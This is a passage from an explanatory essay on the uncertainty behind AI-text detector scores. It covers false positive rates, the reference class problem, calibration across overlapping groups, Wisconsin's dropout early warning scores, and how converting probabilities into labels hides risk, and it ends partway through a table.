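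The next table gives the upper end of the 95% interval for Pangram's false positive rate in each test. Nakajima and Mizuno published theirs, and the others are calculated with the same method. The last column shows how often a flag would be correct if the false positive rate were that high, the base rate were 1% and the detection rate were 90%.

| Test | Human texts | False flags | Upper limit | Predictive value at that limit |
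|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.8% | 33% |
| *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* | 278 | 0 | 1.3% | 41% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.7% | 55% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.19% | 83% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | 0.11% | 89% |

These are pessimistic limits rather than best estimates, and the five tests together make a rate near 1% unlikely for texts of these kinds. But only the teacher's 278 responses were coursework. Epoch AI's limit should be somewhat higher than the table shows, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and a detector that misjudges one passage may well misjudge the same author's others.

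An institution could instead count how many of its own flags were right, but that works badly when flags are rare. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, considers a test that comes up positive once, correctly. The estimated predictive value is 100%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 100%. Adding thousands of negative results does not narrow the interval, because predictive value is calculated only from positive ones. With three correct flags out of three, the interval still starts at 29%.

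Software that ignores how few examples its evidence comes from can give the most weight to its weakest evidence. In Flater's example, the spam filter Bogofilter let through an "urgent buy recommendation" because the message contained words such as "medical" and "share". Each word had appeared in no more than three training messages, all legitimate, so the filter treated it as a near-certain sign of legitimate mail.

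Small tests have also produced uncertain error rates in forensic work. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) reanalyzed a method for judging the purity of cocaine. It had classified all 26 high-purity samples correctly but misclassified two of the eight low-purity ones. That suggests a false positive rate of 25%, but the data are consistent with rates from 5% to 57%. They note that prosecutors in countries such as Spain may treat high purity as evidence of intent to traffic. They propose using a probability distribution for each of the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, and carrying all three through the calculation. This also lets users replace the test's base rate with their own.

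### Many checks, many chances of a false flag

A student hands in many essays during a degree. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is f, the chance of at least one false flag in n human-written essays is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 40 essays, that chance is 33% when f is 1% and 0.4% when f is 0.01%.

The admissions data show the effect on a smaller scale, since each applicant submitted about five essays. In the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays from 2022 and 11.9% of the applicants. If the errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants would have been flagged, so the false flags fell slightly more often on the same people. If a detector responds to a lasting habit in someone's style, a second flag on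 that person's work adds little evidence to the first.

Running several detectors on one text also makes a false flag more likely. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each language model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together the detectors flagged 11.9%, or about one in eight. They would have flagged 21% if their errors had been independent.

The number of papers checked matters even if most flags are right. Do recounts that Vanderbilt University estimated about 750 false flags by applying Turnitin's stated false positive rate of 1% to the 75,000 papers the university had checked in a year. That figure assumes that students wrote every paper without AI. If 10% were AI-generated and the detector caught 90% of those, 91% of the flags would be right, but 675 would still be false.

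### Averages that hide a high rate for some writers

An average false positive rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10.5% of their human-written essays but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The average is still 1%. If 10% of the essays in both groups are AI-generated, a flag is correct 95% of the time for the other students but only 49% of the time for the second-language writers, who also receive more than half of all false flags.

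Liang and colleagues' result suggested a gap of this kind. A common explanation is that detectors look for predictable wording, which is also typical of careful writing in a second language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found, however, that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, cites a comparison of sixteen systems that more often labeled essays by learners of English as machine-written. It criticizes such research for considering only the writer's attributes when looking for unequal treatment, and argues that the conditions in which people write can also distort the results.

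*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions of the same manuscripts polished by a human editor, rather than comparing different writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered MAGE's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Having a text edited might therefore make a student more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector. The study included no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the texts.

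The evidence for other groups is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut all posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, the detector is obsolete, and forum membership is a rough proxy for a diagnosis.

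The admissions study found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is better evidence about current commercial detectors than the 2023 result. But the detectors made so few false flags that the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, extends the comparison to other characteristics, including race, disability, age and dialect. Dividing a set of texts among more groups leaves fewer texts for each. If a detector flags none of 50 essays by students with a particular disability, its false positive rate for them could still be as high as 7%.

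## Whether a rate among similar cases applies to one person

Suppose the student whose essay scored 0.87 studies chemistry and writes in a second language. The university has collected past essays of known origin that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Of 200 such essays by chemistry students, 60 (30%) were AI-generated. Of 200 by second-language writers, 20 (10%) were AI-generated. (These figures are invented.) Both rates are correct and the student belongs to both groups, so the instructor has two different rates for the same student.

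This question is called the *reference class problem*. A *reference class* is the group of cases whose frequency someone uses as the probability for one case, and every person belongs to many such groups. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

The data don't justify using 20%, the midpoint of the two rates. Essays by students who belong to both groups would be better evidence, but there are only ten, and the two rates are compatible with any number of those being AI-generated, from none to all. If two were, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. Narrowing the group further by the student's year and the essay's topic would probably leave no past essays. A complete description fits only this student, for whom the rate is either 0% or 100%, and the instructor doesn't know which.

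Courts face the same problem with statistical evidence. The legal essay *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes borrowing from model selection, a branch of statistics that compares models and usually penalizes complicated ones that fit the data only slightly better. Such methods would probably reject a class of ten essays as too small to rely on. But they can compare only groupings that someone has proposed and recorded, and two very different groupings may perform about equally well.

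### Equally good models that disagree about one person

A classifier makes this choice of group implicitly, because its features determine which cases count as similar. Good calibration doesn't show that the choice was right. A model that gives every essay the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which essays are AI-generated. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) therefore also asks for *sharpness*, meaning that predictions carry information about which cases will turn out positive.

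Two equally calibrated and equally sharp models can disagree about the same people. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, shows this with six patients, three of whom will have a medical event. A method divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. There are nine ways to do this. All nine have the same calibration and separate the patients equally well, but no patient is in the same group in all nine.

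The same thing happens with real patients. Stern reviews a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues used two models to estimate the risk of death for 11,320 intensive care patients. The models were similar in calibration and in how well they ranked patients, and their average estimates differed by only one percentage point. But their estimates for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients, and by more than 20 points, a wider gap than the one between the chemistry student's two rates, for another 19.8%. One reason is that the models, which used 12 and 13 risk factors, had only three in common.

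Stern cites similar results for heart attacks, heart surgery and breast cancer, although the models in some of those comparisons differed in accuracy. Stern argues that a patient has no unique true risk, so the difference between two models' figures cannot be explained as error in estimating it. A model's figure is a probability given certain risk factors, and choosing those factors is a matter of judgment. Lemeshow's team concluded that hospitals could use such models to assess their performance or plan clinical trials, but not to decide a single patient's care.

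The disagreement can arise even between models that use the same features and data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models trained on the same dataset can give very different predictions for a typical case if training involves chance, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept, and cites earlier work that calls the result a "crisis of justifiability". If a second detector with the same error rates as the university's scored the student's essay at 0.40, the university would have to explain why it acted on the 0.87.

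### What an individual risk could be

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, based on a gene she carried. She added that the risk is different for each woman. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) uses her case and others to ask what such a number could mean, and reviews the main interpretations of probability. Each is hard to apply to a statement like "there is a 30% chance that this student's essay is AI-generated".

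In the simplest interpretation, the number is a count in a finite group, such as 60 essays out of 200. The count describes that group and can change if a different group is chosen. In another interpretation, a probability is the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless series of trials under identical conditions. That makes some sense for a coin, but the student wrote this essay only once. Dawid finds the idea of running the student's whole life many times over closer to science fiction than to science, though he allows that a picture of many "possible futures" can help people grasp a number.

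The probability taught at school, in which every outcome is equally likely, applies to a single deal of cards. But it defines "probable" in terms of "likely", which is circular, and its results depend on how someone lists the outcomes. For example, the chance of getting exactly one head when tossing two coins is 1/3 if the outcomes are zero, one or two heads, but 1/2 if the order of the coins counts and the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT.

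A *personal probability* is how strongly a particular person believes something, given the information they have. It can refer to a single essay, but two instructors who know different things about the student can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken.

Dawid also works in the reverse direction, taking individual risks as given and deriving the group frequencies that should follow from them. The forecasts must then match the frequencies in many groups at once, which appears to fix the individual values almost uniquely, though only relative to a stated body of information. Usually nobody can compute these values. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains highly problematic as a philosophical concept, but that people can still put it to good practical use if they know the pitfalls. For example, weather forecasters give different chances of rain for the same day, and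 the public can still compare their records.

Whether a machine wrote the essay is already settled, unlike whether it will rain tomorrow. A figure of 30% can therefore only reflect what somebody knows about the essay's origin.

### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Writers on algorithmic fairness often recommend *calibration within groups*, which means that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the predicted outcome in each group, for example among Black and white defendants. They commonly justify it by saying that a score then "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this justification is mistaken because people belong to more than one group.

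In Hu's example, a model gives a risk score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, formed by combining two races, two ages and two sexes. The score is calibrated within the races, within the ages and within every combination of race and age. In each of these groups, 80% of the people who score 8 have the outcome that the model predicts. It isn't calibrated within the sexes, where the figures are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, scores 8. The probability for her depends on the group in which the reader places her:

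| Emily's group | Share with the outcome among those who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| White people aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Someone who knows only that the model is calibrated by race would conclude that Emily's score of 8 means an 80% probability. That conclusion assumes that race is the right reference class for her and for everyone else who gets a score. Hu thinks this is very unlikely, because it would mean that no other fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the estimate. The mistake is easy to miss because discussions of fairness often use invented people with only one characteristic.

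The 70% comes from the narrowest group in the table, and many readers will prefer it for that reason. Hu notes that the familiar advice to use the narrowest group faces serious obstacles. The chemistry student's case illustrates one of them, because the narrowest group has only ten essays.

A developer could instead require calibration in many overlapping groups at once, which computer scientists call *multicalibration*. Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every possible group. If a model makes any errors, one can define a group of the people it got wrong.

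Multicalibration over a limited list of groups also leaves room for very different scores. Consider two models for the 390 essays by chemistry students and second-language writers:

| Essays | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry only | 190 | 0.305 | 0.274 |
| Second language only | 190 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| Both | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both models' scores average 30% over the chemistry essays and 10% over the second-language essays, which matches the known rates. The models give most students nearly the same score, but for the student in this example, who belongs to both groups, one gives 20% and the other 80%.

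Hu's argument is about what we can infer from calibration, and it doesn't show that calibrated scores are useless. If a university knows that its detector is calibrated for second-language writers as a group, it knows that the scores are not systematically too high for them, but it still doesn't know what a score means for any one writer.

### Using the disagreement to improve the models

If model A gives a group of people an average probability of 30% and model B gives the same people an average of 10%, at least one average is wrong, and counting outcomes in that group will show which. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) presents a procedure called Reconcile that is based on this observation.

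Suppose models A and B each score 1,000 essays. The people running the procedure decide to count a difference of more than 5 points as a disagreement, and to stop once the models disagree on fewer than 5% of the essays.

1. They find the essays on which the models disagree and sort them by which model is higher. On 200 essays, A gives 0.30 and B gives 0.10. On another 100, A gives 0.20 and B gives 0.50. The models agree on the remaining 700.
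2. They measure the true share of AI-generated essays in each of these groups, using essays that neither model saw in training. It is 12% in the group of 200 and 40% in the group of 100.
3. They look for the worst error, which they calculate as the group's share of all essays times the square of the gap between the model's average and the true share. The worst is A's error on the 200 essays, at 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.0065.
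4. They correct A by subtracting 0.18 from its score for every essay in that group.
5. They compare the models again and repeat the process until few enough disagreements remain.

In this case the procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | Group | Correction | Fall in the model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 essays | A from 0.30 to 0.12 | 0.0065 |
| 2 | 100 essays | A from 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.0040 |
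| 3 | 100 essays | B from 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.0010 |

The *squared error*, also called the Brier score, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an AI-generated essay and 0 for any other. A correction of size Δ to a group that makes up a share μ of all cases lowers the squared error by exactly μ × Δ². The corrections have to end because each one lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed minimum, and squared error can't fall below zero.

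Roth and colleagues conclude that when two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can still be improved. They attribute this disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, to developers searching within a fixed family of models, such as decision trees of limited depth. The improved models may lie outside that family.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, implemented the procedure for the first time and ran it on pairs of similarly accurate models for five standard datasets, including ones on reoffending, credit and income. It finished quickly, and the models in each pair then made almost identical predictions. They also found that if one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, reconciling it with others preserves that accuracy, while simple averaging may not.

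But agreement between two models doesn't show that their shared figure is right for each person. After round 1, A gives 0.12 to all 200 essays in the larger group. Perhaps 100 of them come from a course where 4% are AI-generated and the other 100 from a course where 20% are. If neither model distinguishes the courses, they don't disagree, and the procedure has nothing to correct. Someone could later propose a third model that does, and Roth and colleagues describe a way to keep a model open to such challenges. Even then, nobody can tell from outcomes alone whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or half the days, chosen at random in advance, are certain to be wet.

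The procedure also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree, and admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. The student who studies chemistry and writes in a second language is in the same position. The two models for the 390 essays disagree by more than 5 points on only ten of them, or 2.6%, so with the tolerances used above the procedure would stop before making any corrections. For such people, Roth and colleagues suggest extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt, which is feasible for an institution because there are few of them. Giving this student the benefit of the doubt would mean using 0.20 instead of 0.80.

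The amount of data required could be another obstacle. Guaranteeing agreement within 10 points on 90% of cases takes about 800,000 cases by the published formula, before constants and logarithmic factors. Measuring the rate in one group that makes up 5% of the population takes about 2,000, calculated the same way. Roth and colleagues consider the first requirement small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models, but few universities have 800,000 essays of known origin. The formula covers the worst case, so the procedure may well work with far fewer.

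Finally, both parties must accept the same data. Two detector companies that define "AI-generated" differently would disagree about the outcomes themselves, and the procedure can't settle that.

### Choosing the groups according to the decision

Höltgen thinks that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability comes from a method, made up of a simplified description of the case and a rule that turns the description into a number. Even the probabilities of dice depend on choosing to describe the dice as symmetrical. On this view, an individual has no true probability that a method could get wrong, and people can choose a method based on the groups for which they need its predictions to be calibrated.

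Calibration here can apply to any set of cases, not only cases with the same score. Predictions are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of positive cases in it. If a university gives each of the 200 chemistry essays a 0.30 probability of being AI-generated, the predictions add up to 60, and they are calibrated on those essays if 60 are AI-generated.

Höltgen uses umbrellas to show which sets of cases matter for calibration. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. The best rule is to take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, they will correctly predict the person's total annoyance. A different ratio of annoyance would change the threshold, and calibration would then matter on different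 sets of days.

By this reasoning, Jolie's doctors could justifiably call 87% her individual risk, as long as everyone understood that the figure depended on their method. A university could likewise defend its 30% figure if it wants to predict what share of chemistry essays an investigation will find to be AI-generated, and its 10% figure if it wants to predict that share for essays by second-language writers.

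This works well for someone who plans for many cases at similar stakes, but it helps much less with one accusation. The university may care about the total number of students it wrongly investigates, while the student has a single hearing and would prefer the group with the 10% rate. Höltgen's argument doesn't determine whose choice should count. He recommends judging general policies instead of single decisions, and he concedes that it is too much to assume that predictions will be calibrated on a few grave decisions, such as choices of cancer treatment. He still thinks a good record gives some reason, however small, to rely on a single prediction. Hu and Höltgen agree that calibration for every possible combination of decisions would require perfect predictions. Hu infers that calibration can't determine what one person's score means, while Höltgen infers that nobody should have expected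 it to.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which gave middle school students a score from 0 to 100 for their likelihood of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed nearly a decade of DEWS data, covering more than 200,000 students.

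The system sorted students well. Almost 97% of those it classed as low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it classed as high-risk and about 90% statewide. Even so, on-time graduation was by far the most common outcome in the high-risk group.

Perdomo and colleagues then examined how much the information about individual students contributed to the predictions. They separated student features, such as test scores, absences and disciplinary record, from school and district features, such as size, budget and average family income. Adding the student features to a model that already had the school and district features only slightly improved its identification of future dropouts. Among students in the same school environment, the recorded individual features correlated only weakly with graduation. Wisconsin's districts differ greatly in wealth and race, and five schools accounted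 for 10% of the state's dropouts.

A model that uses only school and district features gives every student in a year group at a school the same score, so it is the base-rate model with a separate base rate for each school. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students for extra help with this model would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using DEWS scores. Their argument assumes that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some students respond much better than others, and individual features help to identify them, individual scores could be more useful.

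It isn't clear whether DEWS raised graduation rates. The researchers compared students just on either side of the cut-offs between risk groups. They estimated that assignment to a higher-risk group raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. So the weak result may be due more to how schools used the scores than to the scores themselves.

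A low DEWS score therefore indicated mostly that a student attended a school, in a district, where many students didn't finish on time. That is useful to know, but a counselor who sees a low score beside a name may look for a problem in the student rather than the school. A difference between two classmates' scores was also only weak evidence about which of them would graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions from school or district data were equally reliable and offered a more practical way to improve graduation rates, since the state could direct money or training to whole schools.

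The finding concerns the features that Wisconsin recorded, and a teacher who knows a student well may have much better information. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. A comparable test for AI detectors would measure how much a student's score adds once the instructor knows the course, the assignment and the share of AI-generated essays there. A good detector would probably pass, because its score is based on the essay itself. The test would still be worth running on any product that uses information about a person's surroundings to score that person.

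### What a provider can truthfully say about one score

None of these authors wrote about AI detectors, but their arguments imply different ways to word the score for the chemistry student's essay. In the table, the provider uses the rate for chemistry students.

| If this author is right | The provider could say |
|---|---|
| Stern | "Among essays by chemistry students with similar scores, 30% were AI-generated. Another valid grouping may give a very different figure." |
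| Dawid | "On the information we have, we put the probability at 30%. Someone with other information could reasonably put it elsewhere." |
| Hu | "With scores like this one, 30% of chemistry students' essays and 10% of second-language writers' essays were AI-generated. We don't know which rate fits this student." |
| Roth and colleagues | "We tested our model against a rival on new data and corrected the errors we found. The two models still disagree about this essay." |
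| Höltgen | "Our method gives this essay a probability of 30%. For chemistry essays, its predictions have added up to about the right number of AI-generated ones." |

The views differ mainly over the phrase "this essay's probability". Höltgen would accept it if the provider names the method, and under Dawid's personal interpretation it is acceptable as somebody's own judgment. Stern would report the features with the number, and Hu would want a reason for choosing one group over another. On all four views, the 30% chance is not a property of the student in the way that height or blood type is.

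Wisconsin's explanation of its dropout scores shows how easily a provider can slip from describing a group to describing one person. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student with a score of 60 has data very similar to those of earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time. This is true of the group if the score is well calibrated, and the page lists the main kinds of data that determine which students count as similar. Further down, the page defines the score as "the likelihood that an individual student has of graduating" on time.

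## What is lost when a score becomes a label

Many products show only a label and leave out the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a product labels essays that score 0.51 and 0.99 "AI-generated", and an essay that scores 0.49 "human".

In the invented test of 2,000 essays, 1,000 scored above 0.5 and would get the label:

| Score | Labeled essays | AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
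| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 564 | 94% |
| All labeled essays | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

An instructor who sees only the label can't tell whether an essay belongs to the 60% group or the 94% group.

*The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (Sonntag, Nunnari and Profitlich, 2020) describes the same problem in skin cancer software. If a network gives a mole a probability of 0.51 for benign and 0.49 for malignant, the software usually shows only the more probable class. The user then sees what the paper calls a "verdict for benign" and cannot tell that the model was almost evenly split.

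### How a threshold encodes the costs of errors

Often nobody has chosen the threshold deliberately. The Python library scikit-learn, which many developers use to build classifiers, assigns the positive label to scores above 0.5 by default. Its documentation page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* gives an example in which the best threshold, based on an insurance company's costs, is about 0.02.

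The best threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an essay is AI-generated, C_FP the cost of acting against a student who wrote the essay, and C_FN the cost of doing nothing about an AI-generated one. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper whenever p is above

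t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly acting on an essay is as bad as missing an AI-generated one, the probability threshold for acting, t, is 50%. If a university considers a wrongful misconduct case nine times as bad as missing an AI-generated essay, t is 90%. A private conversation does an honest student much less harm. If missing an AI-generated essay is four times as bad as a needless conversation, t is 20%. An essay with a 78% probability of being AI-generated therefore justifies the conversation but not the misconduct case, and a single label can't express both.

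The formula works only if p is calibrated. The student's raw score of 0.87 is above an 80% threshold, but the measured rate for such scores, 78%, is below it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds don't guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply a fuller version of the formula, which also counts the costs of correct decisions, to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill:

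- 95 for an undetected cancer
- 15 for a detected and treated cancer
- 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumor
- 0 for a benign tumor left alone

Detecting a cancer therefore saves 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The next table applies their published error rates and costs to 1,000 patients, of whom 410 have cancer:

| Threshold | Missed cancers | Unnecessary interventions | All errors | Patients who die or become severely ill |
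|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 80 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 105 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 143 |

In the data from Wynants and colleagues, the 31% threshold produces the fewest errors. The 6% threshold produces 100 more errors, but about 25 fewer patients die or become severely ill. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Wynants and colleagues add that reliable cost estimates are rare and may not carry over from one health system to another.

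The cost of a mistake can also differ from case to case. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) shows that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. If the bank relied on a "fraudulent" label with one fixed threshold, it would make bad decisions on many payments, even if the probabilities behind the label were perfect.

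### Harrell's argument for reporting probabilities

Frank Harrell's *Classification vs. Prediction* concludes that model builders should report probabilities and let users set the threshold. Users differ in how they weigh false positives against false negatives, and a label imposes one weighting on all of them. If the weighting changes, the probabilities remain usable, but somebody has to redo the labels.

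Harrell argues that for a middling probability the best decision is often to collect more data, and that many decisions are reversible, such as starting a drug at a low dose. He is answering doctors who say they need a yes or no because they must eventually treat a patient or not. When a yes or no is unavoidable, he wants the doctor to decide with the patient present, when the consequences are known. For the essay at 78%, collecting more data could mean asking the student for drafts, which an instructor who sees only "AI-generated" has less reason to do.

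Harrell also objects to judging models by accuracy, the share of labels they get right. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), he simulated 400 people whose outcomes depended on both age and sex. The model that ignored sex got the most labels right, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have discarded useful information. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They note that in criminal sentencing, maximizing accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

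Harrell's argument is strongest when the person who decides also lives with the consequences, as a patient does. In a misconduct case, the university decides, but a false accusation mostly harms the student. If each instructor received a probability and chose their own threshold, two students with the same score could face very different consequences. A common threshold that takes the harm to students into account may be fairer, and a university can adopt one and still report the score.

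He does accept labels where there is one right answer and close calls are rary, as when software reads printed letters. Text detectors only partly meet these conditions. There is a fact about how each essay was written, and the best detectors rarely misclassify text written entirely by humans, but essays that mix human and machine writing produce many close calls.

### The two errors in a chest-pain case

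People often use a label to estimate something else, such as a patient's chance of dying. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Jeffrey Humpherys and Makoto Jones examine how this can go wrong. They imagine a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort. A model gives probabilities for five possible causes, and a table gives the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest for each. All the numbers are hypothetical.

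| Cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

The leading diagnosis is reflux, and a system that receives only this label will use the risk for reflux patients, 0.1%. If it received the probability of every possible diagnosis, it would calculate a risk of 5.57%. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, accounts for more than a third of that risk, although its probability is only 4%.

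The calculation multiplies each probability q_i by the risk r_i for that cause and adds up the results:

risk = Σ q_i × r_i

This applies *Jeffrey's rule*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. It gives the patient's actual risk if the model's probabilities are right and nothing else about the patient changes the risk once the cause is known.

Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors in using the label alone. The first is discarding the other probabilities, which can hide a large difference in risk between people with the same label and confidence. Suppose a model gives two patients the same leading diagnosis at 70%, and that diagnosis carries a 1% risk. For one patient, the remaining 30% belongs to a condition with a 2% risk, so the overall risk is 1.3%. For the other, it belongs to a condition with a 90% risk, so the overall risk is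 27.7%.

The second error is assuming that people *predicted* to be in a class have the same risk as people *known* to be in it. Some patients the model labels "reflux" actually have a dissection that it missed, so deaths can be more common in the labeled group than among patients who truly have reflux.

A provider can avoid the second error and still use labels by following the people who got each label and counting what happened to them. In the invented test, treating all 1,000 labeled essays as certainly AI-generated raises the average squared error by 0.044 compared with using the measured rate for each score range. Replacing the implied 100% with 84%, the measured rate for the label as a whole, removes 0.026 of that increase, or more than half. The remaining 0.018 comes from giving one figure to groups whose rates are 60%, 78% and 94%, and removing it requires information beyond the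 label.

### How far a label can mislead

The label's risk and the full calculation can differ by at most

B = (1 − q_c) × the largest |r_i − r_c|

where c is the leading class and i is any other class. The first factor is the probability that the label leaves out, and the second is the largest difference in risk between the leading class and any other. For the chest-pain patient, B is 0.48 × 0.499, or about 24 percentage points. The actual difference is only 5.5 points, because most of the omitted probability belongs to causes less deadly than dissection.

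Suppose that someone will act if the risk is at least τ. If the label's risk is farther from τ than B, the label and the full distribution must lead to the same decision. If it is closer, the decisions may differ. Even when they agree, the decision may be wrong, because both calculations may use the same bad probabilities.

Humpherys and Jones apply the condition to breast imaging, where radiologists sort findings into BI-RADS categories. Category 3 means "probably benign", with a cancer risk of no more than about 2%, and category 4A means low suspicion, with a risk from 2% to 10%. In the example, the actual risks are 1% for category 3 and 6% for category 4A, and a model gives an image a 70% probability of category 3 and a 30% probability of category 4A. The label is "probably benign", which implies a risk of 1%, but the full calculation gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%, above the category's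 ceiling. B, the difference between these two risks, is 1.5 points. The label's risk is only 1 point below the 2% threshold, so the condition does not guarantee that the two decisions agree, and here they differ. If the model gave category 3 a 90% probability, B would be 0.5 points and both risks would be below 2%.

The margin in this example is small. If the risks in the table could be off by half a percentage point, the patient's risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3%. Humpherys and Jones also don't think the calculation justifies moving the image to category 4A, because a BI-RADS category is a radiologist's assessment of an image, not a numerical range.

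A change in the mix of patients can change the label itself. Suppose the developers trained the model where categories 3 and 4A occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10, and a clinic uses it where the ratio is 60 to 40. Relative to category 3, category 4A is six times as common at the clinic, so the odds for this image change from 30:70 to 180:70. The probability of category 4A rises from 30% to 72%, and the cancer risk from 2.5% to 4.6%. The most likely category is now 4A, although neither the image nor the model has changed. This correction assumes that images within each category look the same in both places, as does Elkan's proof of the general formula. If the clinic receives only the label "category 3", it can't make the correction because it doesn't know the original probabilities.

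### Labels that become recorded facts

The next system that reads a label may have no access to the model that produced it. In Humpherys and Jones's insurance example, a doctor asks an insurer to pay for a scan of the chest-pain patient, and the insurer covers such scans if the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. The decision depends on what reaches the insurer and how its rule uses it:

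| What the insurer's rule uses | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All five probabilities | Risk of 5.57% | Approve |
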